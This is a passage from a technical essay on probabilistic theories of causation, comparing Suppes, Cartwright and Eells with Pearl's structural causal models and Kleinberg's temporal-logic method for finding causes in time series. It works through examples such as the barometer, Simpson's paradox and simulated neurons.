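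Rare effects make the shortage worse. The vitamin A study had 8,278 men and 19 carcinomas. Ten yes-or-no factors would divide the men into 1,024 contexts with about eight men in each. At least 1,005 of those contexts would contain no carcinoma, so the observed rate in them would be zero with or without a low intake of vitamin A. If we took the observed rates as the true probabilities, low intake could not satisfy Cartwright's rule however harmful it was.

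With more contexts, it is also more likely that at least one will show a reversal by chance. Suppose a cause raises the probability of its effect in every context, but each context's sample has a 5% chance of showing the opposite. If the errors are independent, all 20 contexts will show the right direction only about 36% of the time. At Berkeley, women did better than men in departments A, B, D and F and worse in C and E, so sex would be a mixed cause under Eells' categories. But the differences in C and E are only three or four percentage points, and chance could easily explain both. Dupré's average is less sensitive to such small reversals. If men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, with the admission rates unchanged, about 43% of the women and 39% of the men would have been admitted.

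We could ignore contexts that contain nobody. Dupré argues that this would have an absurd consequence under the unanimity requirement, because the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer. Alternatively, we could state the rules using probabilities in an infinite imaginary population. Every context would then have well-defined probabilities, but we couldn't learn most of them from any finite log.

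### Can anyone identify a homogeneous context?

Cartwright's contexts are meant to be causally homogeneous, meaning that the cases in each are alike in every other factor relevant to the effect. Suppes doubted that we can know when we have found such a context. He thought it impossible even to consider causally homogeneous situations in the vitamin A study, or in most nonexperimental research.

Suppes also doubted that the notion was well defined. The Berkeley data could be divided further than by department. For instance, the women might have been stronger applicants than the men, with a bias against them only in borderline cases. As far as he knew, nobody had tested this. Dupré similarly saw no reason to think that causal laws have a finest level of description.

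Twardy and Korb answer by distinguishing objective from epistemic homogeneity. A population is objectively homogeneous for an effect if no property we could in principle work out beforehand changes the effect's probability. It is epistemically homogeneous if we know of no such property. Researchers start with epistemically homogeneous groups and divide them as they discover new causes, with objective homogeneity as the standard they are trying to reach. This is a fair reply to the claim that the notion makes no sense, but it means researchers may never know whether they have met the standard.

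Cartwright gives a more practical answer in later work, quoted in notes from the University of Notre Dame. She says that some methods can find one cause without full information about the others. Randomised trials are the clearest example. She adds that the justification for these methods still rests on a formula that holds all the other causes fixed.

Weinberger disputes even that. He argues that Cartwright and Eells ran together two different reasons for holding a factor fixed. One is to remove confounding, the bias that arises when something else makes the cause and the effect correlated, as living in the country does for smokers. The other is to find out how the size of an effect varies. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 0.2 in people with a family history of it and by 0.1 in everyone else, and a quarter of the population has such a history. If nothing confounds the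 comparison, the average reduction is

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125

A researcher can estimate this figure correctly without recording anyone's family history.

This greatly reduces the number of contexts that a program needs in order to estimate an average effect. It does not help with the two coins, where nothing confounds the comparison and the average effect of A is zero. We can only find that A has an effect by dividing the data by B. It also does not let us choose the factors by counting. We can use a log to find which earlier events are correlated with a supposed cause, but which of them we should hold fixed depends on how they are causally connected, which a causal graph represents.

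## The case for structural causal models

Judea Pearl thinks we cannot learn how factors are causally connected just by counting how often they occur together. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) calls a concept associational if we can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal if we cannot. Correlation and screening off are associational, while influence, confounding and intervention are causal. A doctor with a complete table of how often each disease occurs with each symptom still could not work out whether curing the symptom also cures the disease, because the table describes people whose symptoms nobody has interfered with. Pearl concludes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that we cannot test with observational data.

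More data does not remove the need for causal assumptions. A statistician's prior guess about the size of a correlation matters less as the sample grows, but the assumption that a treatment does not change a patient's sex matters just as much however large the sample is.

In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows encode which variables are independent of which, and he regarded causation as a convenient shorthand for those patterns. *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Mackenzie, criticises philosophers for committing too quickly to the language of probability, and he admits there that he made the same mistake. He still sees a use for probability. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Causality*, he explains why with Suppes' example of reckless driving, which people say causes accidents even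 though they know it often doesn't.

### Structural equations and the do-operator

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a background term for everything the model leaves out. For the barometer, let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. These equations reproduce the probabilities used earlier:

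- The pressure is low if u₁ < 0.3.
- The mercury falls if u₂ < 0.9 after a low-pressure night, or if u₂ < 0.1 after any other.
- A storm comes if u₃ < 0.8 after a low-pressure night, or if u₃ < 0.05 after any other.

We have to read each equation in one direction. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote equations such as

symptom = β × disease + u

where β is the size of the effect. Algebra allows us to rearrange this with the disease on the left, as if the symptom influenced the disease. Wright therefore added a diagram with an arrow from disease to symptom. An arrow only allows for an influence, whose size we estimate from data. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, since it means that there is no direct influence at all. In the barometer model, the important claim is that no arrow runs from the mercury to the storm.

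The do-operator replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. This assumes we can change one mechanism without disturbing the rest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), someone pours kerosene into a gas grill and lights it with a match. The flame no longer depends on the gas or the igniter, but it still cooks the meat in the usual way.

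Seeing the mercury fall raises the probability of low pressure from 0.3 to 0.794, which raises the probability of a storm from 0.275 to 0.65. Forcing the mercury down does not change the pressure, so P(storm | do(mercury falls)) remains 0.275.

The figure of 0.275 depends on the graph. Suppose instead that the mercury controlled the pressure, which then controlled the storms. We can choose equations for this chain that give every combination of pressure, mercury and storm the same probability as before. The pressure would be low on 79.4% of days when the mercury fell and on 4.5% of other days.

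| Graph | Chance of a storm if the mercury falls by itself | Chance of a storm if the clerk forces it down |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury ← pressure → storm | 0.65 | 0.275 |
| Mercury → pressure → storm | 0.65 | 0.65 |

No one could distinguish these graphs using a log without times, however long it was. Pearl and Mackenzie use the same pair to show that if the arrows in a Bayesian network represent only independences, the two graphs are interchangeable, and neither implies anything about what happens when someone moves the mercury.

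### From graphs to independences and back

According to the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, once we know its direct causes. Pearl proves that this holds for any structural model without cycles whose background terms are independent. For the barometer, it means that the probability of any combination is the product

P(pressure) × P(mercury | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

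Forcing the mercury down deletes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged.

In a larger graph it is harder to see which variables are independent. Pearl's rule for finding out is called d-separation. A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables S blocks the path if at least one of these is true:

- The path contains A → B → C or A ← B → C, and B is in S.
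- The path contains A → B ← C, and neither B nor any effect of B is in S.

If a set of variables S blocks every path between two variables, those two variables are independent given S. Pressure blocks the only path between the barometer's mercury and the storm, so the mercury and the storm are independent given the pressure.

In the pattern A → B ← C, B is called a collider. Learning about B can make A and C dependent even if they were independent before, which is the opposite of what happens with a common cause such as the pressure. For example, two tosses of a fair coin are independent, but both affect whether at least one lands tails. If we learn that at least one did, the probability that the first landed tails is 2/3. If we also learn that the second landed heads, that probability rises to 1.

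D-separation also makes graphs partly testable. We can't test one missing arrow by itself with observational data, but together the missing arrows imply independences that we can check. If the mercury still helped us predict a storm once we knew the pressure, the barometer graph would be wrong.

We need more assumptions to work backwards from independences to a graph. Faithfulness is the assumption that the only independences in the data are those that d-separation implies. It fails for the contraceptive pill when exactly 15.8% of women not on the pill become pregnant, because the pill's two effects on thrombosis then cancel out. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that we have measured every common cause of the measured variables. It fails for a weather log that records an imperfect gauge reading instead of the true pressure. Both are causal assumptions in Pearl's sense, because neither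 follows from the distribution of the measured variables.

### Which variables to adjust for

Suppose we want to know the effect of X on Y from observational data. A back-door path is a path between them that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Such paths can make X and Y correlated even if X has no effect on Y. According to Pearl's back-door criterion, it is enough to adjust for a set S if

- no member of S is an effect of X, and
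- S blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The effect of setting X is then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X and S = s) × P(S = s)

where the sum is over the values of S. This is Dupré's average with s in place of the background context K. For smokers in the city and the country, it gives the same risks, 0.055 with smoking and 0.035 without.

Dupré's contexts hold fixed the other factors relevant to the effect, whereas Pearl shows that holding fixed the direct causes of X is always enough, provided they have been recorded. If heart attacks have 31 other causes and only two of them influence whether people smoke, a researcher who wants the average effect of smoking needs four contexts instead of two billion.

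Pearl and Mackenzie give an example in which the same numbers must be analyzed in opposite ways. A drug appears to cause heart attacks in both women and men. Women make up two thirds of the people who take it and one third of those who don't.

| | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5% | 5% |
| Men | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone, pooled | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| Adjusted for sex | 23.75% | 17.5% |

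The adjusted figures are for a population assumed to be half women and half men. Sex influences both who takes the drug and who has heart attacks, so we should adjust for it. When we do, we find that the drug is harmful.

Now suppose the first two rows instead show people with low and high blood pressure after treatment, and that the drug works by lowering blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove the benefit we want to measure. If nothing else influences both who takes the drug and who has heart attacks, the pooled figures are the right ones to use, and the drug helps.

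Time order is enough to tell these two cases apart, because a patient's sex comes before the drug and the blood pressure reading comes after it. Suppes considers only earlier events, so he would pick the right variable in each case. But his test would still count the first drug as a genuine cause of avoiding heart attacks, just as it did with smoking and lung cancer.

### An earlier variable that misleads

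Adjusting for everything that came before X might therefore look safe, but it isn't. Pearl and Mackenzie describe a graph for smoking and asthma in which it creates a false link:

smoking ← parental smoking → childhood asthma ← predisposition → adult asthma

Suppose that half of children have parents who smoke and half have a predisposition to asthma, independently of each other. For simplicity, assume that children develop asthma whenever either factor is present. People whose parents smoked become smokers with probability 0.8, and other people with probability 0.2. People with the predisposition have asthma as adults with probability 0.4, and other people with probability 0.1. Assume also that smoking has no effect on adult asthma, and that the data record neither parental smoking nor the predisposition.

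| | Adult asthma among smokers | Adult asthma among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Had asthma as a child | 0.267 | 0.35 |
| Did not | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adjusted for childhood asthma | 0.225 | 0.288 |

The unadjusted figures correctly show no effect, while the adjusted ones make smoking look protective because childhood asthma is a collider. Among people who had childhood asthma, smokers are more likely to have had parents who smoked. Parental smoking would already account for their asthma, so these smokers are less likely to have the predisposition (56% do, compared with 83% of the non-smokers).

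A researcher would not spot this problem from time order or correlation. Childhood asthma comes before adult smoking and correlates with both smoking and adult asthma, so it meets the usual statistical description of a confounder. Pearl therefore urges caution about the common practice of adjusting for as many earlier measurements as possible. If the data included parental smoking, adjusting for both it and childhood asthma would block the path again and remove the false link.

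Suppes' test does better here than blanket adjustment. Smoking does not change the overall probability of adult asthma, so it is not a prima facie cause and the test stops there. But the test would count childhood asthma as a genuine cause of adult asthma, even though only the unrecorded predisposition connects them.

The real study behind this example, by Andrew Forbes and Elizabeth Williamson, used a graph with more arrows. With that graph, they had to adjust for childhood asthma and parental smoking together, as well as for chronic bronchitis, sex and socioeconomic status, but not for parental asthma. They found a small, statistically insignificant association between smoking and adult asthma, which shrank after adjustment.

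In another of Pearl and Mackenzie's examples, smoking causes an unknown abnormality that leads to miscarriages. Researchers who adjust for a woman's previous miscarriages partly hold that abnormality fixed, and so underestimate the harm from smoking. Time stamps could easily hide this mistake. If a log records only whether she smokes at the start of this pregnancy, her previous miscarriages are dated before the smoking and seem safe to adjust for.

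### Working around a hidden common cause

A graph can sometimes reveal the size of an effect even when a common cause is hidden. Suppose an unknown gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, and smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. Pearl and Mackenzie use this hypothetical case to explain what they call front-door adjustment. I have invented the figures:

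- Half of all people have the gene. Of these, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of the others.
- 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, whether or not they have the gene.
- The risk of cancer is 0.01, plus 0.02 for people with tar and 0.05 for people with the gene.

Smokers have a cancer risk of 0.068 and non-smokers 0.022, but most of this difference of 0.046 comes from the gene. A researcher who can't observe the gene can still measure that smoking raises the probability of tar by 0.8, and that tar adds 0.02 to the cancer risk of smokers and non-smokers alike. The product of these two numbers, 0.016, is the true effect of smoking.

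This works only because the graph has no arrow from the gene to the amount of tar in the lungs, and none directly from smoking to cancer. If either effect existed, the answer could be wrong.

### What would have happened

We can also use structural equations to answer questions about a particular day. Suppose the pressure was low, the mercury fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if the clerk had held the mercury up? To answer this, we use what happened to narrow down the background terms, replace the mercury's equation, and solve the model again. Since the storm came, u₃ must have been below 0.8, and the mercury does not appear in the storm's equation, so the storm would certainly have come.

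Would the storm have come if the pressure had been steady? It would have required u₃ to be below 0.05. Given that u₃ was below 0.8, the probability is 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. But we could have written the storm's equation so that, when the pressure is steady, a storm comes if u₃ is above 0.95. Every observed probability and the result of every intervention would be the same, but the probability that the storm would have come under steady pressure would be zero.

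Counterfactuals therefore require more knowledge than interventions do, and even a perfect experiment may not supply it. Pearl gives the example of a trial in which equal proportions of the treated and untreated patients die. The treatment may have done nothing, or it may have killed some patients and saved as many others.

Pearl sees no deep division between general and individual causation. He thinks "Drinking hemlock causes death" and "Socrates' drinking hemlock caused his death" differ only in how much we take into account about the case. Suppes' account of actual causes had trouble with the case in which Billy's rock missed the bottle and Suzy's broke it. A structural model that records which rocks hit gives the right answer, that Suzy's throw was the cause, because the bottle would have broken without Billy's throw but not without Suzy's. Comparing what happens with and without an event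 fails, however, when there is a backup cause. For example, if Watson had not pushed the boulder that killed Holmes, Moriarty would have, and Holmes would probably have died anyway.

### When time order determines the graph

Pearl describes Suppes' theory as a restricted version of the structural approach. To see how restrictive it is, suppose we know the order in which the variables take their values, no common cause is missing, and every combination of values has a positive probability. Suppose also that the causal Markov condition holds, and that each direct cause of a variable makes some difference to that variable's probability given its other direct causes. We can then recover the whole graph from the probabilities, because a variable's direct causes are the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the rest of the past.

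A variable's direct causes all come before it, and none of its effects do. By the Markov condition, the variable is therefore independent of everything else in its past, given its direct causes. If we left out one of these causes, we would miss the difference it makes to the variable's probability.

When some combinations of values have zero probability, more than one smallest set of variables can screen off the others from the effect. In Papineau's example, a virus and a skin infection always occur together. Each screens the other off from the fever, so we cannot tell which one causes it.

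In the weather log, the pressure changes before the mercury, and a storm may follow. The pressure screens the mercury off from the storm, but the mercury does not screen off the pressure, so the pressure is the storm's only direct cause. Time order also rules out the chain that starts with the mercury, so a program could use counts to calculate the correct figure of 0.275 for a forced fall in the mercury.

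Holding fixed everything else that came before the effect is close to applying Suppes' test to the whole past, and it checks for spurious and indirect causes at once. Weinberger (2025) points out that theorists of probabilistic causality generally knew which types of variables to condition on and had most of the elements of a proper account of confounding. They lacked the general account that graphs provide.

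When the time order is known and nothing is hidden, two differences remain between Suppes and Pearl. Suppes accepts any partition that screens off the cause, even if a finer one would show that the cause matters, as the season did for the mercury. The more important difference is that he first discards every event that does not raise the probability of the effect. If we instead look at the whole past, we find that both coins are causes in the coin-flip example, because each coin matters once we know how the other landed. We also find the harm from the pill, whatever the pregnancy rate.

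Pearl would add that these conditions are themselves causal assumptions. A table of probabilities can't show that causes come before their effects, or that no common cause is missing. Suppes could accept this, since he assumed temporal priority and defined genuine causes relative to a chosen set of concepts.

### Limits that graphs share

A program that learns a graph can still miss interacting causes. Many such programs use constraint-based searches, which start by linking every pair of variables and then delete a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or given some of the others. This is reasonable if faithfulness holds, but faithfulness fails in the coin-flip example because each coin on its own is independent of the later event. The search deletes the links between the coins and the event in its first round and never tests the coins together, so it misses both causes,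 as Suppes' first test does.

Hidden common causes are a problem for the whole-past method too. With the imperfect gauge, it would draw a false arrow from the mercury to the storm, so it does no better than Suppes' definitions. In the asthma example, it does worse than they do. The probability of adult asthma depends on smoking once we hold childhood asthma fixed, so the method would draw a false arrow from smoking to adult asthma.

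Graphs can also be unclear about time, which Suppes built into his definitions. Reisach, Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Case For Time in Causal DAGs*, argue that causal graphs without times are ambiguous. For example, a headache at nine o'clock may lead someone to take aspirin at ten, which eases the headache at eleven. If "headache" is a single variable, the graph needs arrows in both directions between aspirin and headache, which form a cycle. Giving each variable a time removes the cycle. Reisach and colleagues propose variables that refer to quantities at one or several times, and argue that the justification for assuming no cycles depends on whether the time order already rules them out.

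### Whether probability is enough

In *Position*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) dispute the claim that causal questions need a special language. They argue that ordinary probability is enough if we write down a joint distribution over every situation we care about, including those that would result from an intervention.

Their main example also concerns aspirin. People with worse headaches take more of it, and their headaches last longer. In one version of the model, people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer on average, even though giving someone twice the dose would halve the expected duration. To find the effect of the dose, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second copy of each variable for a world in which someone else chooses the dose. They assume that

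- headaches are as severe at the start in both worlds,
- duration depends on severity and dose in the same way in both, and
- the dose depends on severity only in the observed world.

The standard rules of probability then give the answer. The same method works for the barometer. We add a second set of variables for pressure, mercury and storm, keep the probabilities for the pressure and for the storm given the pressure, and set the second mercury variable to "falls". The second storm then has a probability of 0.275, which we can calculate without the do-operator. On this view, the do-operator is a convenient shorthand for building the second world.

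Mlodozeniec and colleagues also think structural models can assume too much. The usual definition of a counterfactual keeps every background factor the same as in the actual world. But if one of those factors is the small error in how much aspirin a tablet contains, there is no reason a different tablet should have the same error. With a joint distribution, the researcher can choose which factors the actual and counterfactual worlds share.

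Pearl could accept most of this. In his 2009 paper, he discusses a similar approach, in which statisticians use a single probability function for both observed and hypothetical events, and he agrees that it is legitimate. He claimed only that we can't define causation from the distribution of the observed variables. That distribution does not include the second storm, and adding it requires a causal judgement about which probabilities carry over to the new world. Anyone who believed in the chain from mercury to pressure to storm would carry over different probabilities and get 0.65 from the same log.

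Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree that such assumptions are necessary and describe the disagreement as mainly semantic. They argue that all statistical inference needs assumptions, so needing them is no reason to separate causal inference from statistics. Pearl's remaining objection is practical. Without a graph, a researcher may have to judge whether the value Y would have had under some treatment is independent of the treatment actually received, given Z. Most people find this harder than judging whether one thing causes another, such as whether mud causes rain.

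A log of events records only the observed world, and both sides agree that someone has to supply the connection between that world and the world after an intervention. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' argument therefore does not show that a program can find causes just by counting.

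## Scoring prima facie causes in time series

In 2009 the computer scientists Samantha Kleinberg and Bud Mishra published a method that finds causes in time series mostly by counting. A time series records the same variables at successive moments. Like Suppes, Kleinberg and Mishra start by looking for earlier events that raise the probability of later ones. They then score these possible causes instead of using Suppes' test for spurious causes, because they thought a single earlier event should not be enough to rule out a cause.

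### Hypotheses with a time window

A warning that smoking kills doesn't tell a smoker how likely death is or how soon it will come. *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* therefore uses hypotheses of this form:

c leads to e within r to s steps, with probability at least p

Kleinberg and Mishra write causal hypotheses in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for describing what a system will do, when, and with what probability. Checking a hypothesis against a log requires only counting. *An Algorithmic Enquiry Concerning Causality* (Kleinberg, 2010) gives an example in which c occurs at steps 1, 3 and 6, and e occurs at steps 5 and 7. If e must follow c within one to two steps, it does so after the second and third occurrences of c but not the first, so the estimated probability is 2/3.

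Both c and e can be combinations of events. For example, the cause could be "gene a is active and gene b is suppressed until gene c becomes active". A program could therefore detect the two interacting coins if someone included the right combination among the hypotheses.

The program keeps the hypotheses in which c is a prima facie cause of e. Kleinberg proves that the logical version of this test matches Suppes' definition, given some assumptions about the system.

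To check whether c raises the probability of e within a time window, the program has to compare the chance of e in the window after c with its chance in any other window of the same length. Suppose e occurs at random in 5% of steps. The chance that it occurs at least once in a window of 21 steps is about 66%, whether or not c came first. If the program compared this 66% with the 5% chance for a single step, almost every event would look like a cause.

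### Average significance

Let X be the set of all prima facie causes of e. For each member x other than c, the program calculates how much difference c makes to e when x also occurs:

εₓ(c, e) = P(e | c and x) − P(e | not-c and x)

The average significance of c is the sum of these differences divided by the number of other causes. This is the definition in Kleinberg's thesis, and I use it below. The 2009 paper divides by |X| instead, which also counts c.

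Kleinberg illustrates the score with an invented example in which the probability of lung cancer is 0.85 for smokers with yellow fingers, 0.75 for smokers without them, and 0.01 for non-smokers with them. Yellow fingers score 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, and smoking scores 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84. In the barometer example, the falling mercury scores 0 and low pressure scores 0.75.

The choice of divisor never changes the ranking of causes of the same effect, but it can change how causes of different effects compare. The 2009 version halves the scores when an effect has two prima facie causes, but lowers them by only 2% when it has 51.

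This average takes the other factors one at a time, so 30 other causes require 30 comparisons. Eells' average covers every combination of them, which would mean about a billion contexts. When c and x have time windows, e must fall where the windows overlap. For example, if c occurs at step 0 and x at step 15, and each takes 20 to 40 steps to work, the program looks for e between steps 35 and 40.

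Kleinberg leaves out factors that lower the probability of e, arguing that they could not show c to be spurious, but this seems wrong. Suppose the weather log records steady pressure as an event but not low pressure. Steady pressure screens the mercury off from the storm, but it makes storms less likely, so it is not in X. The program would need to include "not steady" as a separate hypothesis to identify the mercury as a spurious cause.

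### Deciding which scores are high enough

A program that tests hundreds of pairs will find some high scores by chance. If 641 unconnected pairs each had a 1% chance of passing a statistical test, about six would pass. Kleinberg and Mishra therefore try to control the false discovery rate, the share of reported causes that are not real. They accept missing some causes because following up a false one in a laboratory is expensive.

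To control this rate, they need to know how the scores would vary if none of the pairs were causal. They first convert each score to a z-value, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean. The textbook assumption is that the z-values of non-causal pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kleinberg and Mishra instead estimate the curve from the data, using a method from the statistician Bradley Efron. They assume that most pairs are not causal and fit a bell curve, called the empirical null, to the bulk of the scores. The local false discovery rate is then

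fdr(z) = f₀(z) / f(z)

where f₀ is the density of the empirical null and f is the density of all the z-values. If the null predicts 0.1 pairs in some range and the data contain 10, the rate there is 0.01. The program reports pairs whose rate is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.01.

This protects against chance but not against hidden common causes. If one gives a pair an unusually high score, the program will report that pair, and more data will make the mistake more convincing. Kleinberg therefore says that a reported cause is certain to be genuine only if the data include all common causes. *Investigating Causal Relationships in Stock Returns with Temporal Logic Based Methods* (2010) uses the cautious name "just-so causes" for those that pass.

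### Twenty sets of simulated neurons

Kleinberg and Mishra tested the method on simulated recordings of 26 neurons, so they could check the results against the true connections. The 20 data sets each contained 100,000 firings and covered five patterns of connections at two levels of noise. After firing, a neuron rested for 20 steps and could then trigger other neurons during the next 20. The program used this known timing to search only for effects 20 to 40 steps after a firing.

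In the paper's detailed example, the neurons formed a branching tree with ten true links. The program found 641 prima facie causes. Since 26 neurons make 650 ordered pairs, Suppes' two conditions eliminated only nine, and the score had to rule out nearly all the false links. A mismatch between the windows used to compare probabilities could explain why so many pairs passed, though the paper does not discuss this.

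The score separated the true links well. They were the only pairs with z-values above 3, and the highest reached about 8. But seven other pairs also had a local false discovery rate of zero. If the program had reported all 17 pairs, 41% of its discoveries in this data set would have been false. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate below 1%, so the final results probably used a stricter cutoff. Kleinberg and Mishra do suggest sorting through short lists by hand.

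These are the results over all 20 data sets:

| Method | False discovery rate | False negative rate | Share of reported links found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Mishra | 0.0093 | 0.0005 | 96% |
| Granger's test | 0.5079 | 0.0026 | 75% |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0.8000 | 0.0040 | 40% |
| PC algorithm | 0.9608 | 0.0159 | 7% |

The false negative rate is the share of rejected pairs that were really causal. It is low for every method because so few pairs were causal. With ten true links among 650 pairs, a program that reported nothing would have a rate of about 0.015, so the PC algorithm's rate of 0.0159 is very poor.

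### Did the rivals know the timing?

In the economist Clive Granger's test, one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf note in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Restricted Structural Equation Models* that the method relies on the variance of the residuals, meaning the size of the prediction errors. The PC algorithm is a constraint-based search for a causal graph. It deletes the links between independent variables, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can.

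Neither the PC algorithm nor Granger's test had the same timing information as Kleinberg and Mishra's program. The PC algorithm looked for dependence between neurons without considering any delay, although every true effect came at least 20 steps after its cause, so it was unlikely to do well. Granger's test used a lag of 20 steps, the start of the window, because the software did not accept a window. Kleinberg avoided a lag of 40 because the test might then have reported a chain of two links as a direct one.

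Granger's test was also applied to only two neurons at a time, so it could not control for a common cause. In the tree, neuron A triggers both B and C, and the test wrongly linked B to C. Including the past of the other neurons might have avoided this mistake.

The dynamic Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from variables at one time to variables at later times, did have the right window. But the software treated each of the 21 possible delays separately, and Kleinberg counted a link at any of them as a reported cause, so there were 21 chances for an error about each pair. The software was also limited to 30 minutes per data set, and Kleinberg suspected that it was fitting noise.

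The test therefore shows that it helps to know the delay and to condition on other neurons, but not that Suppes' approach outperforms graphical models, which can also use timing. *Fast Causal Network Inference over Event Streams* (Acharya and Lee) uses time order to reduce the number of independence tests, and *Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2019) presents a method designed for large time series. A comparison with methods like these would be more informative. The simulated neurons were also an easy case in some ways, since the data included every common cause and no neuron stopped another from firing.

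### Malaria genes and stock prices

Kleinberg and Mishra also applied the method to real data on the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. Researchers had measured how active its genes were over its 48-hour cycle inside red blood cells. Kleinberg and Mishra checked whether high or low activity in one of 2,846 genes led to high or low activity in another at the next measurement. That gives about eight million ordered pairs of genes, without counting high and low activity separately.

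Kleinberg and Mishra found thousands of prima facie causes with low false discovery rates when they used an empirical null with a mean of −1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.89. If they had used the standard normal distribution as the null, they would have found very few significant causes.

Nobody knew the true connections between the genes, so Kleinberg and Mishra could not validate their results and could only check that they were consistent with existing knowledge. Groups of genes become active one after another during the parasite's cycle, and the inferred links followed this order. This is weak evidence, because we would expect the same pattern if an internal clock switched on each group in turn and the groups had no effect on one another. Kleinberg and Mishra themselves expected many of the causes they inferred to be spurious.

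In the thesis, Kleinberg first tested the method on financial data using simulated returns for 25 stock portfolios. The method had a false discovery rate of 0.0775, compared with 0.6547 for Granger's test. However, these figures depend on what counts as a true cause. In some of the simulations, the same market factors moved every portfolio, but some portfolios responded one day later and others three days later. Kleinberg counted links from the faster portfolios to the slower ones as correct, although neither affected the other and the links came from a common cause, as in the barometer problem.

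In defence, Kleinberg argues that researchers compute these market factors from stock prices, so a portfolio that responds early could influence the factors. The simulation contained no such influence, though real markets may. A separate test used only the part of the returns that the market factors did not explain, and counted only direct links between portfolios as correct. The program found all 18 links, but 86 of its 104 discoveries were false. Granger's test also found all 18, but made 1,442 false discoveries.

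Using real prices for random sets of 100 large American companies, Kleinberg found no significant relationships over the whole period from 2000 to 2007. A search of 2007 alone, with 386 companies, found 27. Most linked a rise in one company's share price to a fall in another's the next day. As with the malaria genes, there was no known set of true causes to check them against.

### How a spurious cause can keep a high score

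Averaging makes it harder for one irrelevant event to rule out a real cause, but it also makes it harder for a real common cause to expose a spurious one. Suppose c is spurious and e has 50 other prima facie causes. One is the common cause, and c makes no difference once we hold it fixed. Each of the other 49 leaves a difference of 0.3. The average significance of c is

(49 × 0.3 + 0) / 50 = 0.294

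The common cause has lowered the score by only 0.006. Suppes' test would have rejected c, provided that the common cause came first.

The same thing can happen to the barometer. Suppose the log also contains 49 events that each make a storm slightly more likely but have nothing to do with the air pressure or the mercury. The falling mercury, which would score zero without these events, now scores about 0.55, compared with 0.75 for low pressure. The ranking is still right, but a score of 0.55 gives little indication that the mercury has no effect on storms.

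Kleinberg acknowledges in *Causal Inference with Rare Events in Large-Scale Time-Series Data* that an event linked to the effect only by a common cause will have a nonzero score, but expects the common cause to score much higher. The barometer example shows that the difference between the two scores need not be large.

Two common causes can distort the score even when they are the only other variables in the log. Suppose rain and roadworks occur independently, each on half of all mornings. Each makes a commuter more likely to take a taxi and to arrive late, but taking a taxi doesn't affect lateness.

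| Morning | Chance of taking a taxi | Chance of arriving late |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rain nor roadworks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On rainy mornings, the commuter is late 76% of the time after taking a taxi and 57% of the time otherwise, because a taxi is a sign of roadworks. Holding roadworks fixed instead leaves the same difference, because a taxi is then a sign of rain. The taxi therefore scores 0.19, although it makes no difference once we hold both rain and roadworks fixed. Suppes' definition handles this case correctly because it allows a partition into all four combinations of rain and roadworks. Adding "rain and roadworks" to the list of possible causes would only lower the taxi's score to 0.13.

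Real causes can also score too low. Kleinberg describes a chain in which W causes X, X causes Y, and Y causes Z. As causes of Z, Y scores 0.9 and W scores 0, because X and Y each screen W off from Z. (The thesis gives X a score of 0.63, but this omits the division by two. The correct score is 0.315.) Kleinberg accepts calling W a cause of X rather than of Z, and notes that W might score higher if the data contained other causes outside the chain. So an indirect cause's score, like a spurious cause's, depends partly on which unrelated events the data include.

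### Later versions of the score

The 2013 paper on rare events uses a version of the score that Kleinberg published in 2011 for effects that are quantities, such as a stock price. This version uses averages instead of probabilities, and causes no longer have to raise the effect. An event is a potential cause if the average value of the effect after it is above or below the overall average.

The contraceptive pill lowers the overall risk of thrombosis, so it fails Suppes' first test, but it remains a candidate under the new rule. If pregnancy is the only other potential cause in the log, the pill scores +0.0004, which correctly reflects its direct harm. But if we add one unrelated cause of thrombosis that raises every woman's risk by the same amount, the pill's score falls to about −0.0003, because its overall benefit now has half the weight in the average.

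The main purpose of the 2013 paper was to find causes that occur too rarely for their probabilities to be estimated reliably. The program adds up the scores of the known causes that have just occurred and compares the total with the actual value of the effect. In one example, two causes with scores of 4 and 3 have occurred, so the expected value is 7. If the actual value is 10, 3 is unexplained. If the unexplained amount averages 3 overall but 10.5 after some rare event, that event probably makes a difference. Kleinberg reports that this method can identify causes that have large effects even if they occurred as few as two times in thousands of observations.

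The calculation assumes that the scores can be added, which is risky if spurious causes keep high scores. In the barometer example with 49 extra events, low pressure and falling mercury would together add 1.3 to the probability of a storm.

Huang and Kleinberg (2015), in *Fast and accurate causal inference from time series data*, deal with this by calculating the scores together instead of one at a time. For the barometer, the idea is to find a baseline b, an effect of low pressure p and an effect of falling mercury m that satisfy three equations:

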